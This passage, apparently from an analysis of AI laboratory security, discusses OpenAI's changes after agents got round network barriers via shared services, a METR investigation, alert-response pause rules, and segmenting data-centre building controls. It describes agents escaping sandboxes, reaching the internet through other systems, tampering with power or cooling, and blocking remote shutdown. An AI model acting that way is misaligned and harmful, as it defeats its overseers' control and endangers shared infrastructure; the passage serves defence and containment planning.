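- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing shared services that could offer a way round these barriers.

The ban on reaching the internet "through another system" matters most because it addresses the chain of systems, not just the particular flaws that agents used.

If the service for web content only provides copies that staff saved beforehand, it works much like an inward-facing diode. But OpenAI will let some lower-risk research use it to fetch live pages, case by case. A live request sends data out, so each approval reopens a conduit. These exceptions could build up in a laboratory for good reasons, as they do at a water utility.

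OpenAI describes several of the changes as still in progress, and METR's investigation did not assess them. OpenAI also writes that no single control should be assumed fully robust. A second layer of network limits helps only if it fails for different reasons than the first, so no single administrator's credential should be able to change both.

OpenAI also now expects its on-call teams to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The company is building a way to stop tests automatically when nobody responds. Models as fast as those in Booz Allen's laboratory could still do a lot in half an hour, so the network limits have to hold until someone acts.

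A laboratory can reasonably disconnect on weaker evidence than a waterworks can, because a false alarm there wastes some computing time and delays a result. A waterworks that disconnects has to send people out to run the pumps.

Data centres that run models also need segmentation, because they have their own OT for cooling, breakers and backup generators. If a model's servers can reach it, an agent that escapes its sandbox could interfere with the power or cooling of everything else in the building. It might also be able to stop staff from switching it off remotely. The building controls should have their own network and accounts, and the main power switches should work by hand.
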